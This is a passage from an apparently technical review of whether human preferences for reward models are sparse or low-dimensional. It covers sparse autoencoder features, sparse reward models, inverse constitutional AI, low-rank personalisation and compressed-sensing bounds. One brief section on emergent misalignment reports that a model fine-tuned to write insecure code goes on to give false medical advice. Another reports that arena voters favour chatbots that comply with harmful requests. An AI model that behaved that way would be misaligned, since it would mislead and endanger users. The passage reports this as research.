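| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

The features also achieve 84% of the embeddings' gain. Movva and colleagues tried autoencoders with 16, 32, 64 and 128 features, and those with 64 and 128 predicted no better than the one with 32. In Community Alignment, going from 32 to 128 features raised the number of distinct named features from 24 to 72, so the extra features described real differences between answers but added little to the prediction. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies the same kind of method to six collections, attributes much of the signal in the embeddings to just 5 to 10 concepts.

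The 32 features miss a third of the reward model's gain, mostly for reasons other than sparsity. The regression on the full embeddings achieves only 77% of the gain, so 23 of the 33 missing percentage points are lost before the autoencoder is applied. Compressing the embeddings into 32 features loses the other ten. Some of the missing signal probably depends on the prompt, which the features ignore. In HH-RLHF, letting the embeddings of prompt and answer interact raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, but the reward model reached 0.789. We can't tell from these results whether the rest comes from a few features that embeddings miss or from many small ones.

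The share of AUC gain also overstates how much the features explain. If each model's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.672 corresponds to about 0.07 bits of information per comparison, and 0.766 to about 0.17 bits. The features therefore provide about 40% as much information as the reward model, though they achieve 67% of its AUC gain.

Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they chose an answer, and these explanations provide a separate check because the method never uses them. Movva and colleagues used a language model to compare 5,000 explanations with the features active in each pair. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This suggests that the features often capture what people noticed. But an explanation counts as a match if it mentions the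 same subject, even if the person wanted the opposite. A third of explanations also matched features that weren't active.

Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 predictive features. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

### What people reward, and where they disagree

People in every collection tend to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, answering directly with practical suggestions raises the win rate by 36 percentage points, and writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowers it by 48. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raise the win rate by 19 points.

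Many other preferences depend on who is choosing and where. Movva and colleagues compared collections by having a language model label 10,000 pairs from each for the same features. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favour a critical stance that stresses harms, while Community Alignment annotators dislike it. LMArena visitors strongly prefer an informal tone, whereas the largest effect in PRISM is a dislike of it. A reward model trained on a mixture of these collections would average the opposing weights, so a weight near zero in the pooled θ could reflect strong but opposite preferences rather than indifference.

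Individual annotators also differ, and in Community Alignment they differ far more over paragraphs versus lists than over any other feature. The weight on paragraphs instead of lists averages −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, and an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. When Movva and colleagues adjusted this one weight for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, the AUC on the person's other choices rose by up to 1.1%, so this feature explains a small but measurable part of the disagreement.

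Features can also mislead a reward model when the prompts are unrepresentative. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers an answer's win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that people disliked answers that lectured them on their environmental impact when they had asked for help with something like a formal outfit or a first website. Hostility to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. A linear reward model could learn a general penalty on sustainability from these choices and apply it to questions about the environment.

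### One feature and a thousand relabelled comparisons

The largest effect on LMArena is a dislike of refusals, which lowers the win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where this feature is strongest, one chatbot correctly declines a harmful or sexual request and the other complies. Visitors nearly always choose the one that complies.

Movva and colleagues tested how much this feature affects training. They ranked the comparisons by the feature, reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of those at the top, and trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the result. They then tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model should score the best answer highest. With no choices reversed, the model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 reversed, it was right on 46.2%. Accuracy on the other subjects, including maths and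 following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

The same feature affects chatbot rankings. LMArena converts its visitors' choices into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. After Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 choices, the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 112.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the labels on one feature changed what the model learned. It shows that a single direction can control an important part of a reward model's behaviour, though the remaining features may still have weight. The intervention also adds a new preference while removing an old one, since each reversed choice rewards a refusal that the visitor had rejected.

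### Few active features, many nonzero weights

The autoencoder would keep few features active in each pair whatever people preferred, because it never sees their choices. To learn about θ, we have to count how many features predict choices across a whole collection. Movva and colleagues list the effect of every named feature, which gives these totals:

| Collection | Named features | Features that predict choices | Estimated effect of 10 points or more |
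|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 14 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 5 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 6 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | 4 |
| All seven | 160 | 98 | 54 |

Over 60% of the named features predict choices, even after a strict correction for testing many features at once, which is more than a sparse θ would normally produce. In Community Alignment, the largest collection, only two of the 31 features fail the test. More data makes small effects easier to detect, so some weights that appear to be zero in the smaller collections may just be too small to detect there.

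Each regression behind the count contains only one feature and length, so if two features tend to occur together, both can predict choices even if people care about only one. Community Alignment, for example, has one feature for writing in prose instead of lists and another for unstructured prose without an outline. Fitting features jointly reduces this problem. When Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features from each of five collections into joint regressions, at least 43 of the 50 remained significant. Overlap doesn't explain the strongest effects, then, though it could still account for many of the weaker ones.

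The sizes of the effects support sparsity more than their number does. On LMArena, four features have effects between 14 and 31 points, and none of the others exceeds 8. If we treat these effects as a rough stand-in for weights, the four account for 87% of the sum of squares. The effects decline more gradually in Community Alignment, where the ten largest are 48, 36, 35, 34, 25, 20, 19, 17, 17 and 14 points, but the top five still account for 72% of the sum of squares. So θ could be approximately sparse, with a few large weights and many small ones, though this is clearer in some collections than in others.

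With only 32 features, however, sparsity hardly saves any comparisons. The dense error rate is d/n, or about 0.003 for 10,000 comparisons if we ignore constants. If ten of the 32 features mattered, the sparse rate, (k/n) log(d/k), would be lower by a factor of about 2.8, but the dense error is already small. Compressed sensing is worthwhile when there are thousands of candidate features, and here the autoencoder has already reduced 1,536 numbers to 32 without using any human choices.

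Answers vary in a limited number of ways, and people's preferences mostly follow those same ways. Either kind of simplicity could explain why a few features account for people's choices. The sparse autoencoder's features are easier to name than those from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. On average, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features received reliable descriptions, compared with 4.9 of 32 for PCA. But Movva and colleagues compared the two methods only on how well people could interpret the features. We would also need to compare the methods' predictions to know whether sparsity has any benefit beyond making the features easier to interpret.

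### Reward models that score sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built sparse features directly into a reward model, SARM, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal numbers halfway through a language model, using the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole passages rather than single words. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and attached a linear scoring layer to the features. They trained this layer and the lower half of the language model on about 80,000 comparisons, keeping the autoencoder fixed.

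The version built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model keeps 4.3 billion parameters and scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues compare this with leaderboard scores including 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 72.2 for a 70-billion-parameter reward model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Two smaller versions, with 2.0 and 2.7 billion parameters, score 62.5 and 64.2, below every dense 7.5-billion-parameter model in the comparison.

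These results show that a reward model can use readable features and still be competitive. They are weaker evidence that preferences are sparse, because SARM has more weights than a dense model. The autoencoder in the larger version has about 65,000 features, 16 times the number of internal values it replaces. Only 192 can be active in any answer, but the scoring layer learns a weight for every feature, with no penalty to push weights to zero. The weights that Zhang and colleagues report are all small and similar in size. For example, the weight on "calculations and programming" is 0.0008, and that on "harmful actions and advice" is −0.0009.

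The degree of sparsity also seems to matter little. In the 2.0-billion-parameter version, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active features from 48 to 240, and the overall score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9. Pretraining the autoencoder does help, since replacing it with a randomly initialised linear layer of the same size lowered the larger model's score from 73.6 to 68.4. That difference reflects what the autoencoder learned from about a billion tokens of text. The missing control is the same half-sized language model with an ordinary dense scoring layer, trained on the same comparisons.

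SARM's weights are useful for making targeted changes to scores. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose while other scores barely moved. An engineer can make such a change when each pair activates few features, even if θ itself is dense.

### A sparse reward model with a dense control

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did include the dense comparison in *SparseRM*. They start with an autoencoder that others had trained on the language model Gemma-2-9B. They use labelled pairs to pick the 128 features that are active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal space. For each answer, they measure how far the model's internal state points along each of the 256 directions,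 then feed those numbers to a small neural network that scores the answer.

They train only the small network, which has 0.13 million parameters. The other reward models they tested have between 39 and 108 million trainable parameters, according to the conference version (Liu and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 labelled pairs are enough to reach the accuracies below, which are the share of pairs in which each method scored the preferred answer higher. Two of the test collections concern safety and the third concerns truthfulness.

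| What the small network receives | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activation values of the sparse features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Using 256 selected directions is almost as accurate as using the whole internal state. On a safety test of 1,000 pairs, the difference is 0.3 points, or three pairs. But random directions come within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on finding the right features. The only truly sparse input, the features' own activation values, is the least accurate on SafeRLHF. The selected directions work better because an answer has some value along every one of them, which means SparseRM gives its network a short, dense list of numbers.

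The selected directions had an advantage when the reward model judged unfamiliar answers. Liu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write new pairs, used each reward model to discard doubtful ones, and trained the chatbot on the rest. The chatbot scored 79.9 on SafeRLHF with the selected directions and 78.7 with the whole internal state. The selected directions also led by 0.9 points on Red-Teaming and 0.3 on TruthfulQA. Liu and colleagues attribute this to features that change less between human-labelled and machine-written answers. That stability would be useful because training keeps moving a chatbot towards new kinds of answers, but the gains are small, and the method reports its best checkpoint out of five rounds.

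### Preferences as a short list of principles

Sentences offer another way to compress preferences. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a few written principles that let a language model reproduce people's choices. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. Findeis and colleagues run the process backwards:

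1. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each principle to the comparisons, and the program counts the correct and incorrect votes.
4. The principles with the most correct votes, minus incorrect ones, form the constitution.

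The lists are short, with five principles by default and three in some experiments. Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. They extracted principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often with the principles as without them. The principles had little left to explain because the model had already learned similar preferences in training.

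A harder test reversed all the human choices. GPT-4o then agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with a constitution. In a second test, which used 324 comparisons to extract the constitution and 324 to test it, the figures were 34% and 61%. The constitution's few sentences clearly carried information about the choices. But inverting GPT-4o's default answers, which amounts to the one-line rule "choose the answer you think is worse", would have beaten the constitution in both tests, with about 73% agreement in the first and 66% in the second.

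Like that rule, a constitution can be short without θ being sparse. The language model that applies a principle such as "be helpful" may use thousands of features to determine what counts as helpful in each case.

Individual principles are often weak predictors. Findeis and colleagues tested principles describing possible biases on about 13,000 comparisons, recording how often each applied and, when it did, how often it predicted the chosen answer. A preference for overly lengthy answers applied to 97% of PRISM comparisons but predicted the chosen answer in only 57.7% of them. A preference for numbered lists was 71.6% accurate when it applied, but it applied to only 17.7% of comparisons. As with the autoencoder features, some preferences reversed between datasets. Favouring neutrality over information predicted the chosen answer in 58.0% of relevant PRISM comparisons and 40.8% of those from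 Chatbot Arena, LMArena's predecessor.

Short lists can also capture differences between people. Findeis and colleagues built a constitution for each of two Chatbot Arena users, using 9 choices from one and 12 from the other. Each constitution improved predictions for its own user but transferred poorly to the other. They picked users whose preferences differed and tested each constitution on the choices used to build it, so the result illustrates the idea but does not measure accuracy.

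The Inverse Constitutional AI paper acknowledges that quite different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well. Movva and colleagues' comparison supports this. They took the top ten features from each method in five collections and counted how many significantly predicted choices when fitted together. The count was 43 of 50 for their own method and 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When they combined both lists in one regression, 34 and 21 remained significant. Each list therefore left out predictive features that the other had found. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena.

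### How few cues people use

Psychology offers a reason to expect sparsity that doesn't depend on language models. People have limited time and attention, so they may consider only a few features, which psychologists call cues, before choosing. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a simple version of this idea called take-the-best, one of a family of fast-and-frugal heuristics. A person using it checks cues in order of importance, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and picks the option that cue favours.

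Take-the-best shows how someone can use few cues per decision without having a sparse θ. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no cues, and each separates the options in half of all pairs. The person looks at two cues on average, but a linear model that reproduces all their choices needs a nonzero weight on every cue. Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on work because each is larger than all the later ones combined.

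These weights are still close to sparse. The first five account for 99.9% of the squared length of θ, and the tenth cue decides only about one pair in a thousand. If people checked cues in a fixed order, a sparse method would lose very little. But the order may change with the question. Someone might look first at accuracy in a medical answer and at humour in a birthday poem, and a single θ covering both would need large weights on more features.

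Choice experiments in economics offer a closer equivalent of a zero weight. People choose between options described by a few attributes, such as the price, duration and comfort of a journey. Some respondents ignore an attribute throughout, which economists call attribute non-attendance, so their weight on it is zero. But if one person ignores price and another ignores comfort, a model fitted to both people's choices will have nonzero weights on both attributes. Two chatbot answers can also differ in thousands of ways that nobody has listed, whereas these experiments list only a few attributes.

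The experiments in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) come closer to that situation. The researchers asked 450 people to judge moral dilemmas and 449 to choose between films. Each person made 20 choices. An embedding model represented each option as 4,096 numbers. A language model compared pairs of options, listed reasons for choosing each one, and condensed these into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. The researchers then fitted each person's preferences using only those ten dimensions.

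For the 153 people in the dilemma study who gave only choices, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points more accurately than ten random directions. For the 152 in the film study, the gain was 6.8 points. Both studies were pre-registered, and both differences were far too large to be chance. So a person's choices among complicated options depend heavily on things that a short list of plain words can describe.

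Ten random directions are a weak baseline, however. On average they retain only about 0.2% of the variation among options described by 4,096 numbers, while the named dimensions retain about 15%. PCA is a fairer comparison because its ten directions retain as much variation as any ten can. The named dimensions predicted choices better than PCA for the dilemmas and about equally well for the films, even though they captured only about half as much variation. This suggests that people respond to certain meaningful qualities and not just to whatever varies most.

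In other conditions, people saw the model's guesses about what they valued and could correct them. For the dilemmas, letting people accept or remove each guess raised accuracy by another 4.5 points, and letting them choose from five levels raised it by 2.3. For the films, the five levels added 2.6 points, and accepting or removing guesses made no reliable difference. People preferred the corrected description in every condition, even when the corrections didn't reliably improve predictions. A description can seem right to someone without capturing what drives their choices, which is also a reason for caution about the annotators' explanations in Community Alignment.

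These results don't show how many of the ten dimensions each person used. The fitting method shrinks weights without setting any to zero, so everyone ends up with ten nonzero weights. Each dimension can also combine all 4,096 numbers in the embedding, so the same preferences may have no zero weights when expressed in those original features.

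## The case for few dimensions instead of few features

Preferences with no zero weights can still be simple if people's weight vectors lie near a subspace, the set of all mixtures of a few shared directions. Several methods for personalising reward models assume this kind of structure, with people differing only in how much of each direction their weights contain.

### Two numbers, six nonzero weights

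Suppose two tastes, for thoroughness and for friendliness, account for all the differences between people, and each affects six features. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Feature | Thoroughness | Friendliness | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | −1 |
| Worked examples | 3 | −1 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Bulleted lines | 2 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Warmth | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
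| Jokes | −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Caveats | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −2 |

Ana's weights are the thoroughness column plus half the friendliness column. Ben's are the friendliness column minus half the thoroughness column. Two numbers describe each person completely, yet neither person has a zero weight on any of the six features. An ℓ1 penalty on those features would push the weights toward zero anyway, and might well remove Ana's small liking for jokes.

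If we know the two directions, call them u and v, we can write θ = αu + βv, and then

$$\theta \cdot x = \alpha\,(u \cdot x) + \beta\,(v \cdot x)$$

Each comparison now measures two unknowns, α and β, however many features there are. With 1,000 features, the error rate falls from 1,000/n to 2/n.

However, finding the shared directions requires data beyond one person's choices. Any single θ lies on a line, so it is one-dimensional whatever the person values. Low dimension is therefore a claim about a group of people. Principal component analysis finds the directions from how answers differ, and low-rank reward models do so by comparing people.

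### Directions from the ways answers differ

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, split one reward model into many. Their method has four steps:

1. Run both answers in each of 550,000 comparisons through a frozen model, and record the numbers that feed its final layer. There are 2,048 for the smaller model they used and 4,096 for a larger one.
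2. Subtract the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen answer's. Call the result z.
3. Find the principal components of these differences, in order of how much variation each captures, and treat each one as a separate reward score.
4. For a new user, test 100 of these scores on a few of that user's comparisons, and give more weight to the scores that predict the choices well.

Luo and colleagues offer an argument for why principal components should match preferences. They take the Bradley–Terry objective, add a penalty λ on the squared length of the weight vector w, and assume that z averages zero. When reward differences are small, they find that the best w satisfies

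$$\Sigma w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\,w$$

where Σ is the average of zzᵀ and c is a constant. This is the equation that defines principal components. But c comes from the slope of the logistic curve and equals −1/4, so the equation requires Σ to have a negative eigenvalue, and a matrix of this kind never has one. The only solution is w = 0.

The argument fails because it assumes that the average of z is zero, which discards the information about what people tend to choose. If we keep the average, z̄, the same approximation gives w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹z̄. This solution shrinks the directions of greatest variation, whereas PCA favours them. Reversing every recorded choice shows the problem more simply, since each z becomes −z but the principal components don't change. The components describe how answers differ, and people's choices matter mainly in step 4.

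Luo and colleagues tested whether the components are useful, using test categories as stand-ins for users. They adapted to each category in the RPR benchmark, such as humour or scientific rigour, with five comparisons. For RewardBench, which covers subjects such as safety and reasoning, they used 15. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Where they tried two kinds of random direction, it shows the result for the better one.

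| Frozen model and benchmark | One shared score | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model, RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama3-8B reward model, RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model, RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |
| Gemma-2B reward model, RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama3-8B reward model, RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model, RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

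The principal components beat random directions in every row, so the main ways in which answers vary seem to be a good place to look for preferences. In the first row, though, random directions supply 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained over the shared score. Much of that gain therefore comes from adapting to the category at all, rather than from the choice of directions. A category like humour also has one consistent criterion, so it is probably easier to learn from five comparisons than a person's mixed tastes.

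"Few" here means dozens. Accuracy rose with the number of components and levelled off at about 100, and most of the best components were among the first 40. A single component of the Gemma-2B reward model predicted 96.4% of the humour comparisons, against 69.0% for the shared score. Luo and colleagues picked it as the best of 100 on a category with just over 80 examples. The best of 100 random guessers would score only about 65% on that many examples, so luck doesn't explain the result. The component was also joint best for user-friendliness, which suggests it mixes several qualities.

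### Directions from the ways people differ

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn the directions from many people's choices. A frozen reward model describes each answer with 4,096 numbers, e. A matrix A, shared by everyone, turns these into B basic rewards, and each person i combines the basic rewards with their own weights wᵢ:

$$r_i = w_i \cdot (A e), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \theta_i = A^{\top} w_i$$

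Training fits A and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry model. When a new person arrives, A stays fixed and only that person's B weights have to be estimated. If B is 10, the newcomer's comparisons determine just ten numbers, because the 40,960 numbers in A were already fitted to other people's comparisons. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so they can't reverse a basic reward. If some people like long answers and others like short ones, the basis must therefore cover both tastes.

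This kind of pooling needs a record of which choices came from the same person, because LoRe learns the directions from how choices vary between people. An ordinary reward model can learn from everyone's comparisons without that record.

The table shows accuracy for people whose choices were not used to learn A. The shared model is a single Bradley–Terry model fit to the same 4,096 numbers.

| Data | Comparisons from each new person | Shared model | LoRe |
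|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, very diverse | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Simulated people, nearly uniform | 9 | 93.1 | 96.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training comparisons per person | 50 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 training comparisons per person | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

Bose and colleagues created each simulated person as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so the simulated preferences have at most ten dimensions by construction. The simulations therefore test the algorithm, but not the assumption that human preferences have few dimensions.

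The Reddit data come from 40 real annotators, half of whom supplied the training comparisons. Increasing the training data from 100 to 150 comparisons per person cut LoRe's lead over the shared model from 6.2 points to 2.4. The shared model had 4,096 weights to estimate from only 2,000 comparisons in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Part of LoRe's advantage may therefore come from working better with scarce data rather than from capturing individual taste.

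The most striking result, and the hardest to explain, is on PRISM, where accuracy rose by ten points with about four comparisons from each new person. Four replies to a given set of pairs can form only 16 patterns, so a method that relies on them can sort people into at most 16 groups. For comparison, Movva and colleagues gained at most 1.1% in AUC by adjusting the most disputed feature for each person. A useful control would give every newcomer the crowd's average weights on the same basis, to separate the benefit of a better shared model from that of personalisation. Some of the gain probably comes from personalisation, since LoRe's accuracy rose on all the datasets as newcomers supplied more comparisons.

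B was chosen from a range of 2 to 50 using validation data, so these results are compatible with dozens of dimensions or a handful. A similar method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needs five comparisons from a new user to outperform a standard reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises both methods for estimating each user's weights separately and treating the estimates as exact. This is a serious weakness with only four or five replies, because many different weight vectors will fit them equally well.

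### A shared sense of distance

People may also share a view of which items are similar, even if they want different things. The ideal-point model gives each person a point u, which represents their perfect item, and assumes that they prefer whichever item is closer to it. This allows for an ideal length, which a single weight on length can't express. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, let a matrix M, common to everyone, define distance. A person then prefers the item with features a to the item with features b if the following is negative:

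$$a^{\top}Ma - b^{\top}Mb - 2u^{\top}M(a-b)$$

The first two terms are the same for everybody. The last term is the familiar θ·x, with θ = 2Mu and x = a − b. If M has rank r, everyone's θ lies in the same r-dimensional subspace.

Pooling greatly reduces the number of measurements each person needs, because M takes many measurements to learn but has to be learned only once. With d = 1,000 features, M contains 500,500 distinct numbers and each ideal point adds 1,000, so someone working alone would need at least 501,500 measurements. If 10,000 people split the measurements for M, each needs about 1,050, most of them for their own ideal point. If M also has rank 10, each person needs only about 11.

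These figures are counts of unknowns, based on exact numerical replies. For noisy choices, Canal and colleagues prove that the excess prediction loss shrinks with the square root of the ratio of unknowns to comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess loss of 0.1 would take about 1,100 comparisons per person in the rank-10 case. The proof for low rank also requires the number of people to grow as d², which would mean about a million people here. Canal and colleagues suspect that a number proportional to d is enough.

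They tried the full-rank version on the colour preferences of 48 people, who compared 37 colours described by three features. A learned common M predicted choices much better than the standard colour distances did. It was slightly better than a separate M for each person when people answered fewer than 20 pairs, and worse when they answered many. The learned metric depended mostly on lightness, one of the three original features, so in this small case the important direction was nearly a single feature.

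Few people would answer 1,000 comparisons so that a company can locate their ideal point, so it matters whether a few answers each from a very large crowd would be enough. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that if M has full rank and the items have no special structure, d or fewer exact measurements per person reveal nothing about M, even with infinitely many people. Each person's ideal point adds d unknowns, so for any M we propose, some set of ideal points fits the measurements.

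There are ways around this. Wang and colleagues show that if groups of items lie in low-dimensional subspaces, a few comparisons per person can determine M within each subspace, and we can then assemble the full matrix from the pieces. If M has low rank r, each person adds only r unknowns, and any measurements beyond those r provide information about M. The theorem also lets the false ideal points depend on which pairs each person received. If researchers assign pairs at random, such dependence is implausible, and averaging exact replies over many people would identify M. If people give choices instead of exact replies, we would also need an assumption about how often they err.

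### The bottleneck argument

The essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that human values must be low-dimensional for an AI system to learn them. It suggests that evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour locally. It treats human inconsistency as a hopeful sign, because lossy compression produces it.

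The essay's main support is a calculation about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that an algorithm will perform within ε of an expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of recorded demonstrations m satisfies

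$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here k counts all the features, including any with zero weight, and γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. The essay uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and compares 10 features with 1,000. The formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million | 177 |
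| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |

The essay's arithmetic is therefore correct, after rounding, for both the 20 billion demonstrations and the saving of about 200 times. But the essay treats the bound as the number of demonstrations needed for learning, while Abbeel and Ng prove only that this many are enough.

A better bound removes most of the saving. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* gives a similar guarantee without the factor of k, so the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Abbeel and Ng required the combined error across all k feature totals to be small, but each total only needs to be accurate separately because the absolute weights sum to at most one. For the longer horizon, and with every other source of error set to zero, the new bound is about 191 million demonstrations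 for 1,000 features and 108 million for 10, which reduces the saving from 177-fold to 1.8-fold. Syed and Schapire believe the improved count also applies to Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm.

Neither bound is about comparisons, and neither guarantees that anyone's values can be recovered. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may match the expert's performance without finding the expert's true reward function. They also assume the features are known, so having only ten dimensions helps in their setting only if we already know what those dimensions are.

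The essay proposes a test based on how quickly the gain from further comparisons falls off. If values have about k dimensions, this should happen somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons, and the essay predicts an elbow in the curve near 150 for k = 10. But k log k is then about 23 and k² is 100, so 150 requires an additional constant that the essay doesn't derive. The error rate k/n also falls smoothly and has no natural elbow. Where a curve seems to flatten depends on how often people err and on whether the directions are fixed beforehand or have to be learned. Luo and colleagues' accuracy on RewardBench levelled off after about 15 comparisons, with 100 directions fixed beforehand. The shared model in the Reddit experiment was still improving between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons. A more informative test would keep the people and the answers the same, vary the number of learned directions,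 and check at what number prediction stops improving.

### One direction for goodness

A commenter on the essay offered different evidence, from research on emergent misalignment. When researchers train a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, it begins to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as giving false medical advice. One direction in the model's internal space, or a small number of them, often controls this change. The commenter inferred that a very small subspace underlies the model's understanding of morality.

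Another commenter replied that a direction for goodness isn't a short description of goodness. A model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction works because the rest of the model already contains the concept. So the number of directions doesn't determine how much data a mind needs to learn what goodness is.

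The first commenter accepted most of this but argued that the concept of goodness must still be limited in size. Everything a model knows, including what it knows about goodness, is stored in its weights, and a model with 8 billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes. The commenter also guessed that if we could rank actions by how good people think they are, fewer than ten principal components would explain most of the variation.

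The limit of 8 gigabytes is too loose to help. It amounts to 64 billion bits, and a comparison supplies at most one bit. If goodness took up a thousandth of the model, teaching it from comparisons alone would require at least 64 million comparisons. The guess of about ten components would matter more, but the essay's thread contains no measurement to support it.

The elephant reply seems right about learning values from nothing. Reward models, though, start from language models trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so comparisons only have to select and weight existing concepts. The number of candidate directions matters for that task. But finding one direction after training doesn't show that the selection was easy, because every linear reward model ends up with a single direction, θ, whether its weights are sparse or dense. If the learner has to search all 4,096 dimensions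 for that direction, the problem still has 4,096 unknowns.

### A learned prior in place of sparsity

Assuming that a signal is sparse, or that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, rules out most of the possible answers in advance. A generative model can also narrow the possibilities, without a formula for the signal's structure, by learning from examples which signals are likely. Recovery then means searching for a likely signal that fits the measurements.

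Ma, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Posterior Sampling of One-Bit Compressed Sensing*, prove that this works when the measurements are noisy signs. Their method draws a signal at random from the learned distribution after reweighting it by how well each signal explains the observed signs. The number of measurements depends on the covering number, which is the smallest number of regions of radius η that together contain nearly all the probability. When there is little noise, the required number of measurements is of order

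$$\frac{\log(\text{covering number})}{\eta^2}$$

Ma and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that no reliable method can avoid the dependence on the covering number.

The log covering number plays the same role as the earlier count of bits, and it lets us compare different kinds of structure. For η = 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, a known ten-dimensional subspace has a log covering number of about 23, ignoring constants. Vectors with 10 nonzero entries out of 1,000 have about 77, because we must also identify which entries are nonzero. With no structure, 1,000 dimensions give about 2,300. A learned distribution could fall anywhere in this range. It would give a lower value than sparsity if people's weight vectors clustered into a modest number of types, even if every vector were dense.

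Human error makes the guarantee much weaker. With more noise, the bound gains a factor of σ²/η², where σ is the size of the noise relative to a typical measurement. For an annotator who is right 84% of the time, σ is about 0.55 and the factor is about 30. Some of this factor may come from the generality of the proof, since Matsumoto and Mazumdar's result for sparse vectors with moderate error doesn't have it.

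The theorem also assumes normally distributed measurements and a learned distribution close to the true one. Ma and colleagues tested the approach on photographs of faces and ImageNet pictures, with diffusion models supplying the prior. A diffusion model can learn faces because photographs of faces are plentiful. But nobody observes a person's weight vector directly, so the training examples would have to be estimates from people who had each made thousands of comparisons. The Reddit data that Bose and colleagues used contain 40 such people, with about 4,000 comparisons each, a very small sample for learning a distribution over 4,096 weights.

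## The case that human preferences are not sparse

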